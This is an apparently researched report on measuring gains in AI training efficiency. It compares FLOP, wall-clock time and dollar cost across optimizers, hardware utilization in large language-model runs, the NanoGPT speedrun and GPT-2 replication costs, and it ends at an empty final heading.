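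Other kinds of sparsity turn less of their FLOP savings into time savings. Developers can set most of a network's individual weights to zero and, in principle, skip the corresponding multiplications. But GPUs are built to process large, regular blocks of numbers, so the scattered operations that remain run far less efficiently. Another technique replaces one convolution with several smaller ones that approximate it. Ma and colleagues cite a case in which this cut FLOP by 75% but made the network slower on a GPU.

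### Optimizers that take fewer but costlier steps

Researchers who develop optimizers often measure progress in training steps, which don't measure FLOP, time or dollars. An optimizer is the rule that uses the gradients from each batch to update the parameters. AdamW, the standard choice for language models, adjusts the size of each parameter's update using a running record of that parameter's gradients. This takes only a few operations per parameter. Shampoo, SOAP and Muon treat each weight matrix as a whole, which can reduce the number of steps but requires more computation per step.

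Muon keeps a running average of the gradients for each weight matrix, M, and replaces it with

O = M(MᵀM)^(−1/2)

This keeps the directions of the update but gives them all equal strength. Computing O exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates it with several rounds of matrix products. For an m × m matrix, each round takes 3m³ multiply-adds, or 6m³ FLOP. Ordinary training takes 6m² FLOP per token for the same matrix, so the extra arithmetic is

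extra share = rounds × m / tokens per batch

With five rounds of Newton–Schulz iteration, a model width of 4,096 and a batch of 1 million tokens, Muon adds only 2% to training arithmetic. The rule of six (6 FLOP per parameter per token) leaves out Muon's extra arithmetic, however large it is. In the simplest implementation, every GPU repeats the whole Newton–Schulz calculation. If 64 GPUs share the batch, each processes about 15,600 tokens, and the extra arithmetic rises to 131% of the GPU's ordinary training arithmetic.

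The AlgoPerf benchmark tests whether new optimizers save time. Its organizers at MLCommons fix the hardware, the models and a performance target for each task, then measure how long each optimizer takes to reach the target. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023), which introduced the benchmark, explains that counting steps would miss the advantages of methods that use time a chip would otherwise spend waiting for data, or that save memory and so allow larger batches. The first competition also included randomly drawn variants of the tasks to make it harder to tailor an entry to the known ones, according to *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025). Distributed Shampoo won the division that allowed tuning for each task, and Schedule-Free AdamW, which needs no planned schedule for its step size, won the division without such tuning.

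*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports a second round, with nine tasks on four A100s. Each entry had to use the same settings for every task, apart from the batch size. The table shows results from the language-modeling task. NAdamW is closely related to AdamW. JAX and PyTorch are software frameworks.

| Optimizer | Steps to target | Time per step (NAdamW = 1) | Share of time budget used |
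|---|---|---|---|
| NAdamW (JAX) | 47,039 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| Muon (JAX) | 40,724 | 1.16 | 0.43 |
| Schedule-Free AdamW (JAX) | 57,242 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| AdamW (PyTorch) | 44,503 | 0.93 | 0.38 |
| Muon (PyTorch) | 39,220 | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| AdEMAMix (PyTorch) | 30,636 | 0.96 | 0.27 |

In JAX, Muon needed 13% fewer steps than NAdamW, but each step took 16% longer, so it saved no time. Schedule-Free AdamW needed 22% more steps but finished in 37% less time. In PyTorch, Muon needed 12% fewer steps than AdamW and finished in 16% less time. The PyTorch version divides the matrices among the GPUs and does Muon's extra matrix multiplications in 16 bits. These engineering changes matter most when the optimizer takes up a large part of each step. On an advertising task with very large matrices, Muon's steps took 1.96 times as long as NAdamW's in JAX and 1.24 times as long in PyTorch.

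Across all nine tasks, ranking the 13 entries by steps instead of time moved none by more than one place. This probably understates the difference, because Kasimbeg and colleagues had no step counts for runs that missed the target within the time limit. An optimizer that needed few steps but took too long on each one would still count as a failure.

The choice of target changed the ranking more than the choice of unit did. When Kasimbeg and colleagues made every target 10% easier, AdEMAMix, which combines a short and a long memory of past gradients, rose from 12th place to 2nd. When targets were 12% easier, the PyTorch version of Muon rose from 6th to 1st. Training length also matters. In a study they cite by Wen and colleagues, Muon did best in short runs, but SOAP and another optimizer overtook it in longer ones. So a measured speedup applies only to a particular level of performance, even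 when the unit is time.

### Reference system time

Few researchers have access to the same machines, and even one machine can run at different speeds on different days. Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023), in *No Train No Gain*, proposed a way to express every run in hours on a standard machine:

reference system time = number of steps × time per step on the reference machine

A researcher can train on any machine, then measure the average time per step over 1,000 steps on the reference machine. If a run took 50,000 steps and the reference machine needs 0.8 seconds per step, the run counts as 11.1 hours, regardless of how long it actually took.

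Kaddour and colleagues used this measure to test six methods that their developers had presented as speeding up training. They gave each method 6, 12 or 24 hours of reference time to train BERT, and tested four of the six on T5, another language model. The reference machine had one RTX 3090 for BERT and one A100 for T5. With 24 hours, none of the methods clearly improved performance on downstream tasks over ordinary training with AdamW.

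Some methods did help in short runs. Layer stacking trains a shallow model first, then copies its layers to make a deeper one, so the early steps take less compute. After 6 hours, a T5 model trained this way scored 38.9 on a test of following instructions, compared with 34.2 for ordinary training, which would have looked like a large speedup if the comparison had stopped there. After 24 hours, it still scored 38.9, while ordinary training had reached 39.5.

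Other methods take extra time to choose which examples to learn from. One of them, RHO loss, took about 5.3 times as long as ordinary training for the same number of steps. When Kaddour and colleagues didn't count that extra time, RHO loss reached a slightly lower validation loss, 2.19 instead of 2.21, but did worse on later tasks. They also tested Sophia, an optimizer whose developers had reported a twofold speedup over AdamW in steps, compute and time. Kaddour and colleagues found no speedup even when they didn't count Sophia's extra calculations, so slower steps can't explain the result, and the original gain didn't carry over to their models and settings.

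The learning-rate schedule is one likely cause of such disappointments. The learning rate sets the size of each update, and models usually perform best only after it has fallen close to zero. Suppose a standard method takes 10 hours to run 100,000 steps and a new one takes 8. After 8 hours, the new method has finished its schedule, while the standard one is still making large updates and performs worse. The standard method might have done equally well in that time with a schedule of 80,000 steps, so the apparent speedup may come from the schedule. The same mistake can occur if researchers plan the runs in FLOP and compare them in hours. Kaddour and colleagues recommend setting the schedule in the same unit as the budget and comparing models only at the end.

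Reference system time makes results comparable between laboratories, but the results still depend on which machine is the reference. Based on tests by Ma and colleagues, switching from MobileNet v1 to MobileNet v2 would count as a 1.4-fold gain in speed if the reference were the phone processor, but as a 27% loss if it were the GPU.

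## Has hardware utilization improved over the years?

Developers of large language models got about 23% of their chips' peak speed in 2019 and roughly 40–55% in the early 2020s. Figures published since then have been no higher. Engineers kept improving their code, but because clusters grew and new chips became harder to use fully, much of that work went into keeping utilization steady.

### Reported figures since 2019

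The table lists figures for ten runs. The two oldest come from NVIDIA's papers *Megatron-LM* (Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues, 2019) and *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, 2021). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the figure for Google's PaLM, and *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* calculates the figure for Meta's first LLaMA from the model's training speed. ByteDance's figure is in *MegaScale* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2024), Meta's for Llama 3.1 is in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), and DeepSeek's is in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*.

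For Llama 4 Behemoth, Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) gives only a speed, 390 trillion FLOP/s per GPU, which is 39% of the 16-bit peak if the GPUs were H100s. The two runs from late 2026 appear in *BaGuaLu-2* (Zhai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) and in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the first open-weight model from the company Reflection.

| Model | Year | Chips | Utilization | Basis |
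|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM, 8.3 billion parameters | 2019 | 512 V100s | 23% | 30% on a single GPU |
| Megatron-LM, 1 trillion parameters | 2021 | 3,072 A100s | 52% | Counts recomputation |
| PaLM | 2022 | 6,144 TPU v4s | 46% | |
| LLaMA 65B | 2023 | 2,048 A100s | 49% | |
| MegaScale, 175 billion parameters | 2024 | 12,288 GPUs of the A100's generation | 55% | Speed test |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 8,192–16,384 H100s | 38–43% | |
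| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 2,048 H800s | 39% or 44% | 8-bit run, 16-bit peak |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | 2025 | 32,000 GPUs | 39% | 8-bit run, 16-bit peak |
| BaGuaLu-2, 1.04 trillion parameters | 2026 | 12,288 GPUs | 35% | |
| Beam | 2026 | 6,144 GB300s | 21% | 18% with slow periods after restarts |

Epoch AI found that hardware utilization grew 1.1× a year in a sample of 22 models, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.0 to 1.2. It left utilization out of its breakdown of compute growth because it considered both the sample and the effect too small.

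### What the figures count

The 2021 figure is too high to compare with later ones because NVIDIA counted recomputed activations, which raised the total from 6 to 8 FLOP per parameter per token. Without them, utilization was about 39%. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) reports the same effect for an 8-billion-parameter model on 256 GB200s. Counting the recomputed forward pass raised reported utilization from 26% to 33%, with no change in speed.

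DeepSeek-V3 has two figures because there are two ways to count attention. Utilization is 43.7% if the count includes every pair of tokens and 38.9% if it includes only the pairs that the model uses. The rule of six, which leaves out attention, gives about 35% at the reported 272.8 billion tokens a day. All three figures are relative to the 16-bit peak, although DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8 bits. Against the 8-bit peak, they would be half as high, and Llama 4 Behemoth's would drop to about 20%.

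Beam's developers trained in 16 bits and also left attention out of their count of arithmetic, which they estimated at about 2% of the total in pretraining. Utilization fell to 7.7% when they later trained on passages of 512,000 tokens. Part of that drop may come from omitting attention, which accounts for a much larger share of the arithmetic at that length.

### Why utilization falls on larger clusters

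To train one model on thousands of GPUs, developers split the data and the model among them, and the GPUs have to exchange results at every step. Some connections between GPUs are much slower than others. On Beam's cluster, a GPU could send data about 18 times as fast within its rack as to another rack.

Adding GPUs lowers utilization mainly because the batch, the data that the model processes in one step, can't keep growing with the cluster. Beyond some size, larger batches make training less effective. If the batch stays the same size as GPUs are added, each GPU has less arithmetic to do between exchanges of data. When Jiang and colleagues held the batch fixed and went from 3,072 GPUs to 12,288, utilization fell from 59.1% to 55.2% with their MegaScale software and from 48.7% to 41.2% with NVIDIA's Megatron-LM. When they let the batch grow with the cluster, in tests on a larger model, Megatron-LM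 lost only 1.6 percentage points and MegaScale almost nothing.

**Idle time in the pipeline.** In pipeline parallelism, each group of GPUs holds some of the model's layers and passes its results to the next group. Some groups have nothing to do at the start and end of each step. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives the size of this loss:

idle time / working time = (p − 1) / (v × m)

Here p is the number of groups, v is the number of separate blocks of layers in each group, and m is the number of pieces into which developers split each pipeline's data. Llama 3.1 used 16 groups. When Meta went from 8,192 to 16,384 GPUs with the same total batch, each pipeline received 16 passages per step instead of 32. If each group held 8 blocks and each piece was one passage, idle time would have risen from 6% to 12% of working time. That is enough to lower utilization from 43% to 41%, the drop that Meta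 reported. DeepSeek-V3's pipeline was idle for 2.06 seconds of each 19.9-second step.

In a mixture-of-experts model like DeepSeek-V3, sending tokens to their experts and back can take up to 60% of training time without optimization, according to NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026). Matrix multiplication, which GPUs do most efficiently, takes about 70% of the time in Llama 3's 405B model and less than 50% in DeepSeek-V3. Both of the 2026 runs in the table trained mixture-of-experts models, which probably explains some of their low utilization.

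The router can also overload some GPUs. Zhai and colleagues found clear imbalances in 2.9% of training steps, with up to 2.6 times the average load, and the extra activations could fill a GPU's memory and crash the run. In a test on 512 GPUs, recomputing all activations prevented the crashes but lowered utilization from 30.0% to 24.6%. A restart took as long as 16 normal steps. If every imbalance had caused a restart, effective utilization without full recomputation would have been only about 20%.

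Memory bandwidth has grown more slowly than peak compute. An H100 has 3.2 times the 16-bit peak of an A100 but only 1.5 to 2 times the main-memory bandwidth, so memory-bound operations reach a smaller share of the newer chip's peak. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* points out that a GPU waiting for memory may still look busy to monitoring software. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that, with present technology and a three-month limit, training runs above about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP would be inefficient because moving data would start to take most of the time. That threshold is about 6,000 times the FLOP used to pretrain Beam.

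One broken GPU can stop an entire run, so runs on larger clusters stop more often. *TrainMover* (2024) cites an average of 7.9 hours between failures for a job on 1,024 GPUs and 2.7 hours for Llama 3's run on 16,000. After a restart, Beam's run typically took 34 minutes to return to 90% of its normal utilization, which is why its average utilization was 18% instead of 21%.

Utilization doesn't include the time when a run is stopped, so the table doesn't show the progress developers have made in reducing that time. Meta lost 56% of the time to failures when it trained OPT-175B on 992 A100s, according to *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024). Meta kept Llama 3.1 training more than 90% of the time. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites 97% over three months for ByteRobust on 9,600 GPUs. Increasing the share of time spent training from 44% to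 97% would make each chip-hour 2.2 times as productive at the same utilization.

Beam's run spent 77% of its time on steps that counted toward the final model. That share rose to 92% after a late round of fixes. Pretraining used about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 14% of what Beam's GPUs could have done at their 16-bit peak, even excluding the 1.7 days when the cluster did other work. DeepSeek-V3 used about the same number of FLOP and took 2.8 million GPU hours, compared with 3.0 million for Beam, although Beam's chips had 2.3 times the peak 16-bit throughput.

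### How much engineering recovers

Jiang and colleagues measured how much each of their changes added to utilization on a fixed cluster of 256 GPUs. Together, the changes raised utilization from 47.7% to 65.3%, a factor of 1.37.

| Change | Percentage points added |
|---|---|
| Exchanging data while the GPUs calculate | 6.2 |
| Changes to the model's layers and attention | 5.6 |
| An optimizer that tolerates larger batches | 3.0 |
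| Faster kernels | 1.7 |
| Other improvements | 1.1 |

Only about half of the gain comes from engineering alone, because the changes to the model and optimizer alter what the GPUs compute. Jiang and colleagues tested these changes on a smaller model and found that they did not noticeably raise the loss.

Some of the losses had mundane causes. A few of ByteDance's machines were about 10% slower than the rest and held up all the others, and removing them raised utilization by 0.7 percentage points. On Beam's cluster, one kernel took up so much of each GPU that it delayed communication, and replacing it cut the time per step by 10%.

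### The dispute over 20× and 2×

In early 2026, a commenter disputed Steven Byrnes's guess that optimizing the system, including its kernels and number formats, could make training up to 20 times as efficient. The commenter replied that the utilization of large runs had varied less than twofold in six years, from 30% in 2019 to at most 55%. However, the 30% was for a single GPU. The 512-GPU run had 23% utilization, and starting from that figure, the range is 2.4-fold.

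Byrnes then rewrote the passage to separate two comparisons. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* keeps the 20× as a guess for improving a "slapdash" implementation with the model and hardware fixed, and suggests perhaps 3× once the easy gains are gone. It also accepts that utilization has stayed roughly flat from year to year, because companies keep moving to faster chips and larger clusters.

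ByteDance's tests show how software can improve more than utilization does when clusters also grow. Suppose a company moves from 3,072 GPUs running Megatron-LM to 12,288 running MegaScale. Its utilization rises from 48.7% to 55.2%, or 1.13×. With Megatron-LM, utilization would have fallen to 41.2% on the larger cluster, so MegaScale raises utilization 1.34× there. On a logarithmic scale, more than half of that gain only makes up for the growth of the cluster. A forecaster who already counts the additional chips should therefore multiply by 1.13, not 1.34.

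The 20× figure is harder to support, because a run that ends at 40% utilization would have had to start at 2%. That could happen if the first version used 32-bit arithmetic. At half of an H100's ordinary 32-bit peak, it would run at about 33 trillion FLOP/s, about a twelfth of Llama 3.1's 400 trillion. For code that already uses 16 bits, the measured gains are much smaller, such as 1.6× for nanoGPT from a better attention kernel and a padded vocabulary. Even 3× is at the high end of what researchers have measured for whole runs.

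### How much room is left?

A run at 40% utilization can't gain the full factor of 2.5 on the same chip in the same format, because even a large matrix product doesn't reach the peak. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which reports 56% utilization on 128 H100s, cites a best achievable speed of 794.5 trillion FLOP/s, or 80% of the peak. With that limit, a run at 40% could double its speed, and the *Deep Ignorance* run could become 1.4 times as fast. If utilization grows by Epoch AI's 1.1× a year, it would take about seven years to go from 40% to 80%. If FLOP efficiency improves by 3× a year, it provides the same twofold gain in less than eight months.

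New chips create more room to improve utilization. Beam's developers sustained about 470 trillion FLOP/s per GPU, 18% more than Llama 3.1's, but on a chip with 2.3 times the peak. Throughput could therefore have risen by a theoretical maximum of 4.8× for Beam, compared with 2.4× for Llama 3.1 on 16,384 GPUs. Some of that room is usable, since NVIDIA reached 1,233 trillion FLOP/s per GPU with DeepSeek-V3 on GB300s, 2.6 times Beam's speed, though it may have used a narrower number format.

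A new number format can push reported utilization above 100%. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) measures 4-bit training against the 16-bit peak and notes that the result is not capped at 100%. On a GB300, whose 4-bit peak is six times its 16-bit peak, the cap would be 600%.

But this extra room comes from chip makers raising peak speed, so it can't sustain a separate exponential trend in utilization. Between the 512-GPU run of 2019 and Llama 3.1 on 16,384 GPUs in 2024, sustained speed per GPU rose from 29.5 to 400 trillion FLOP/s, a factor of 13.6. Higher peak speed accounts for a factor of 7.6 and higher utilization for a factor of 1.8. If Beam were the endpoint instead, the utilization factor would be 0.9.

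## What happens when one training task is measured in all three units?

Programmers have trained models of GPT-2's quality many times since OpenAI trained the original in 2019. Several published the time, the hardware and enough detail to estimate the FLOP, so this task has an unusually good record in all three units. From 2019 to early 2026, the resources needed to match the largest GPT-2 fell by roughly 1.6–1.7× a year in FLOP, 1.9× in time on chips of equal peak speed, and 2.5× in dollars. The FLOP rate is the least certain, because OpenAI never published how many passes GPT-2 made through its training data.

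### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun has the most detailed record, though it starts only in 2024. Entrants use eight H100s to train a language model until its loss on FineWeb, a collection of web text, falls to 3.28. The target comes from Karpathy's 2024 reproduction of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters), a run that took 45 minutes. Under the rules in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024), entrants may change the model, the optimizer and the batch size, but not the stream of training tokens. They must also submit enough runs to show, at the 1% significance level, that the average loss meets the target.

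The rule about tokens excluded a real reduction in training time. In January 2025 one programmer reached the target in 2.77 minutes, faster than the record at the time, by using a better method of splitting text into tokens. The method nearly halved the vocabulary, which reduced the arithmetic in the last layer. Jordan lists the run as notable but outside the rules.

METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, counted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026. The record time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes in that period, a factor of 31. By April there had been 82 records, and the time had fallen by a factor of 33 (METR, 2026). In June, Wang (2026) reported that a project using AI to do AI research had cut the record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds.

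In October, *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) described the latest record, which cut training time from 39.9 seconds to 6.7. That is about 400 times as fast as the 45-minute baseline. Brunborg's program retrieves hints for the model based on n-grams, which are short sequences of tokens. Looking up stored text takes memory and time but very little arithmetic, so a FLOP count would mostly leave out the lookups.

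At a constant rental price of $3.44 per H100-hour, the baseline costs $20.64 and the March 2026 record costs $0.66, so the dollar cost falls by the same factor as wall-clock time. Finding the improvements cost much more. METR estimates that contributors had spent about 1,650 hours on them by April 2026, worth about $250,000 at $150 an hour.

A 31-fold gain in under two years is more than 6× a year, but much of it came from catching up with existing research. Karpathy's baseline followed GPT-2's design, so early entrants could apply techniques that other researchers had published since 2019. METR credits 6.7× of the gain to imported ideas, 3.0× to adapted ones and only 1.6× to ideas that originated in the speedrun. From January 2025 to April 2026, when few ideas were left that were easy to import, training time fell by 57%, or about 2× a year. Gundlach spreads the whole gain over the seven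 years since GPT-2 and gets 1.61× a year in FLOP.

### How much of the speedup came from fewer FLOP?

Gundlach asked two AI systems, Claude and Codex, to estimate the training tokens and FLOP of each record-holder. The estimated FLOP fell almost as fast as the training time. Of the 31× speedup from 2024 to 2026, a factor of about 28 came from doing less arithmetic and a factor of only about 1.1 came from other gains.

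Jordan's own figures for the first eight months support this. The number of training tokens fell from 10 billion to 0.73 billion, a factor of 13.7, while training time fell from 45 minutes to 3, a factor of 15. Model size barely changed, so FLOP fell by about as much as tokens did, and the remaining factor of 1.1 came from performing more FLOP per second. By the rule of six, which counts six FLOP per parameter per token, utilization rose from 35% to 38% of the 16-bit peak.

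However, the 10% effect is about as large as the error in the FLOP estimates. The rule of six leaves out attention, which adds 8% to the baseline's arithmetic if the count skips unused pairs of tokens and 15% if it doesn't. Many later records limit most layers to short stretches of text, so they do less attention arithmetic per token. Including attention could therefore raise the measured gain in FLOP enough to eliminate the 1.1× effect.

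Gundlach found a larger gap between FLOP and time on the speedrun's second track, which uses a model of 350 million parameters. That comparison starts from a later record because the first record has no information on FLOP or tokens.

### Engineering gains that the total hides

Karpathy's baseline already used FlashAttention, fused kernels and PyTorch's compiler. At 35% utilization it was about as efficient as many large commercial runs, so most of the easy gains in speed came before the first record. The 1.1× figure therefore doesn't mean that engineering matters little in general.

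Entrants also found more gains that don't come from reducing FLOP than the total suggests. The table lists record-setting changes that sped up training without lowering the usual FLOP count. The first three come from Jordan's list of records and the last from Brunborg's.

| Change | Training time | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing Muon's extra calculations among the GPUs | 15.2 to 13.1 minutes | 1.16× |
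| Upgrading to PyTorch 2.5 | 13.1 to 12.0 minutes | 1.09× |
| Storing activations in 16 bits | 8.2 to 7.8 minutes | 1.05× |
| Exchanging gradients more efficiently and upgrading to PyTorch 2.9 | 180.8 to 173.8 seconds | 1.04× |

Together these give a speedup of about 1.4×. If the net gain was only 1.1×, other changes must have slowed the GPUs' arithmetic by about a fifth. Some features that entrants added to the model, such as gates and skip connections, involve little arithmetic but take time to move data. Smaller batches also make the GPUs update the model and exchange gradients more often per token. These features still saved time overall by reducing the number of tokens needed, but part of the engineering work went into offsetting the time they added.

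The first change in the table is also hard to classify. It reduced the arithmetic the GPUs did, but it counts as a non-FLOP gain because the rule of six omits the optimizer.

*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, a contributor's breakdown of the records from July to October 2025, gives engineering a larger role. It estimates that ten changes to the model and training method saved 19 seconds and six engineering changes saved 9. These categories do not correspond exactly to FLOP and non-FLOP gains. One engineering change halves the arithmetic in a matrix product by exploiting symmetry. Updating the embeddings on every second step counts as a change to the training method, although it saves time largely because the GPUs exchange those gradients half as often.

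Another engineering change saved about 1.5 seconds by altering the number of scalars, which are single numbers that weight connections in the model. Training was noticeably slower with 64 scalars than with 56 or 72. The contributor suspects that a memory access pattern caused the slowdown but has not confirmed this.

### What the speedrun's clock includes

Fixed overhead takes up a larger share of the time in shorter runs and can come to dominate it. Suppose loading data and other fixed tasks take two seconds. They would make up less than 0.1% of the 45-minute baseline, 2% of the 1.43-minute record and 30% of a 6.7-second run. Halving the FLOP in the 6.7-second run would make it only 1.5 times as fast, and an analyst might wrongly conclude that the new method used the hardware inefficiently. Gundlach expects this problem to grow and recommends measuring FLOP and training tokens as records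 get shorter.

Gundlach names kernel warm-up and data loading as the overheads to watch. Since February 2025, however, the rules have moved kernel warm-up into an untimed stage that uses dummy data. The clock also excludes compilation, which took about five minutes for the three-minute record of early 2025. Jordan banned one compiler setting that saved about 3 seconds of timed training but added about 25 minutes of untimed compilation. The timed training therefore leaves out some of the time that someone would wait for a model, or that a cloud provider would charge for.

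The official times are also indirect measurements, because H100 servers differ slightly in speed. Each entrant reruns the previous record and subtracts the improvement from the record's official time. METR describes an entrant who reran an official record of 86.10 seconds in 86.74 and then reached 86.22 with new changes. The improvement was 0.52 seconds, so the official record became 85.58. Small errors can build up over dozens of records, but they can't account for much of a 31-fold gain.

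### From 2019 to 2024

To find how much engineering had contributed before the speedrun began, Gundlach compared two training runs of GPT-2 XL, the version with 1.5 billion parameters. Estimates put OpenAI's 2019 run at $43,000 to $50,000, and Karpathy reproduced the model in 2024 for $672. Gundlach divides the higher estimate by 10 for cheaper hardware and by 3 for fewer FLOP, then compares the result with the actual cost:

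$50,000 / (10 × 3 × $672) = 2.5

Gundlach reports a residual of about 2.25, which would be the non-FLOP gain. The formula gives 2.25 if the hardware factor is 11, the more exact figure in the appendix, and 2.1 if the cost is $43,000 and the hardware factor is 10. Gundlach warns that prices and the number of epochs could each be off by a factor of four, so the true residual could be negligible or fairly large.

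The hardware factor compares a TPU v3, an AI chip from Google, with an H100. Gundlach gives the TPU device 420 trillion FLOP/s at $8 an hour and the H100 1,979 trillion at $3.44. The H100 figure is twice the chip's ordinary 16-bit peak of 989 trillion. NVIDIA quotes the higher number for matrices in which half the entries are zeros in a set pattern, which the chip can skip. Ordinary training doesn't use such matrices. With the lower peak, hardware price-performance improves by 5.5× instead of 11×, and the residual doubles.

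| Cost in 2019 | H100 peak (trillion FLOP/s) | Hardware gain | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 1,979 | 11× | 2.3× |
| $43,000 | 1,979 | 11× | 1.9× |
| $50,000 | 989 | 5.5× | 4.5× |
| $43,000 | 989 | 5.5× | 3.9× |

The $43,000 estimate assumes 32 TPU v3s running for 168 hours at $8 an hour each. Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), calls them chips, but $8 an hour bought a device with four chips, according to Synced's *The Staggering Cost of Training SOTA AI Models* (2019). Synced also cites a report that GPT-2 used 256 TPU cores at a total of $256 an hour. At eight cores per device, that is 32 devices, or 128 chips. The dollar figure is therefore right for a run of that length, and only the word "chips" is wrong. A week on just 32 chips would have cost OpenAI about $10,800.

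Gundlach's 420 trillion FLOP/s also describes a whole device, so the price and the speed are both per device. Confusing cores with devices can cause large errors. A reply to sharemywin's Hacker News post, *How much would it cost to replicate GPT-2's model?*, quoted a figure of $2,048 an hour, which treats each of the 256 cores as a device costing $8 an hour. The reply then quoted the correction to 32 devices and $43,000 for a week.

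The length of the run is less certain. Synced noted in 2019 that OpenAI had not specified it, while Karpathy gives 168 hours, or one week. If the run took two weeks, the cost and the residual would both double.

Gundlach puts the cost of Karpathy's 2024 replication at $672, while Jordan puts it at $576. Both figures fit a 24-hour run on eight H100s, at $3.50 and $3.00 per GPU-hour respectively. This difference alone would change the residual by 17% if the analyst kept the same hardware factor.

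### How many FLOP did GPT-2 take?

The corrected residual of 3.9× to 4.5× is suspiciously large. It would mean OpenAI used only about 10% of its chips' peak speed in 2019, while NVIDIA reached 23% on 512 GPUs that year. A likely reason is that GPT-2 took more FLOP than Gundlach assumes.

Epoch AI estimates that one pass through GPT-2's training text was about 10.7 billion tokens. Gundlach assumes ten passes, in line with Karpathy's figure of 100 billion tokens. According to Epoch AI's database, one paper gives 12 passes, based on communication with GPT-2's developers, and another gives 20 or 100. Epoch AI uses 20.

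Each run's utilization can be calculated without prices. The 32 devices could have done 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP in 168 hours at full speed. The replication used somewhat fewer than 30 billion tokens, or about 2.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which is 39% of what eight H100s could do in 24 hours. The table compares the two runs.

| Passes through the data | GPT-2's FLOP | Utilization in 2019 | Gain in FLOP to 2024 | Gain in utilization to 2024 |
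|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6 × 10²⁰ | 12% | 3.6× | 3.3× |
| 12 | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 14% | 4.3× | 2.8× |
| 20 | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 24% | 7.1× | 1.7× |

A hundred passes would have taken 9.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, more than the devices could have done in a week at full speed. Gundlach rejects 20 passes because they imply a non-FLOP gain below 1, which would mean that engineering got worse. That objection no longer applies if the H100's ordinary peak is used, because 20 passes then imply a gain of 1.7×. They also imply a utilization of 24% in 2019, close to NVIDIA's figure for that year.

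In every row, the last two columns multiply to 12×, the reduction in training time on chips of equal peak speed. It is uncertain how much of that reduction came from fewer FLOP and how much from faster execution. Multiplied by a constant 5.4× for hardware, based on Karpathy's rent of $3.50, the 12× accounts for the 64-fold fall in cost from $43,000 to $672.

Most of the FLOP saving came from how Karpathy used data. He trained the replication on FineWeb-Edu, a set of educational web pages, and went through the text only once. It matched GPT-2 XL on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most sensible continuation of a passage. Gundlach suspects that better data at a fixed size contributed only 2–4× over this period and that avoiding repeated passes explains much of the rest. FineWeb-Edu may also suit HellaSwag especially well, so the gain could be smaller on another test.

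### From 2019 to nanochat

Karpathy's later project nanochat, a compact program for training a chat model, extends the comparison to January 2026. The target was GPT-2 XL's score on CORE, which combines 22 tests of reasoning and knowledge. Training to that score took 3.04 hours on eight H100s and cost about $73, down from $43,000. Karpathy calls this a 600-fold reduction in cost, or about 2.5× a year.

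Byrnes offers a possible breakdown in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*: 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from optimizing code for the hardware, and 8× from better data. These multiply to 600. Byrnes chose the factors to see whether a broader account of progress could fit the total, and did not measure them separately. Only the hardware factor comes from a published trend, a 30% yearly rise in FLOP/s per dollar.

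The nanochat run used a recorded 4.33 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and its eight GPUs ran at 50% of their 16-bit peak. Better algorithms and better data both reduce the FLOP needed, so Byrnes's factors of 5× and 8× multiply to 40×.

| | Hardware price-performance | FLOP | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's guess | 6× | 40× | 2.5× |
| Calculated, 10 passes in 2019 | 6.3× | 22× | 4.2× |
| Calculated, 12 passes in 2019 | 6.3× | 27× | 3.5× |
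| Calculated, 20 passes in 2019 | 6.3× | 44× | 2.1× |

Byrnes's guess agrees well with the calculation for 20 passes. The comparison can't test the split between algorithms and data, since both changed between the two runs. Byrnes gives data a large share because CORE tests knowledge and reasoning, for which educational text is probably more useful than the Reddit-linked pages OpenAI used. Data's share might be smaller if the target were loss on ordinary web text.

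Nanochat also gives a second estimate of non-FLOP gains since 2024. It used 6.2 times fewer FLOP and 7.9 times fewer chip-hours than Karpathy's 2024 replication, so utilization improved by a factor of about 1.3. That is more than Gundlach's 1.1× for the speedrun but still a small part of the total gain. The two runs had different targets, HellaSwag and CORE, so the FLOP figure is less reliable than the utilization figure.

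The 7.9-fold gain in time is much smaller than the speedrun's 31-fold gain, although many of nanochat's improvements came from the speedrun. Some techniques work less well on larger models. Jordan scaled up the speedrun's program of October 18, 2024, to 1.5 billion parameters and matched GPT-2 XL on HellaSwag at a cost 2.5 times lower than that of Karpathy's replication. Entrants had by then made a 3.4- to 3.8-fold gain on the small model. Karpathy also wanted methods that work for models of many sizes, while speedrun entrants can tune everything for one model and one target.

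For the same reason, Gundlach's highest estimate probably doesn't apply to GPT-2 XL. Multiplying the speedrun's gain of roughly 30× by a tenfold gain from data gives about 300×, or 2.2× a year since 2019. But both factors come from the smallest GPT-2. For GPT-2 XL, the largest, nanochat's gain in FLOP was 22× to 44×, including the gain from better data.

### Why Whitfill's estimate is so much higher

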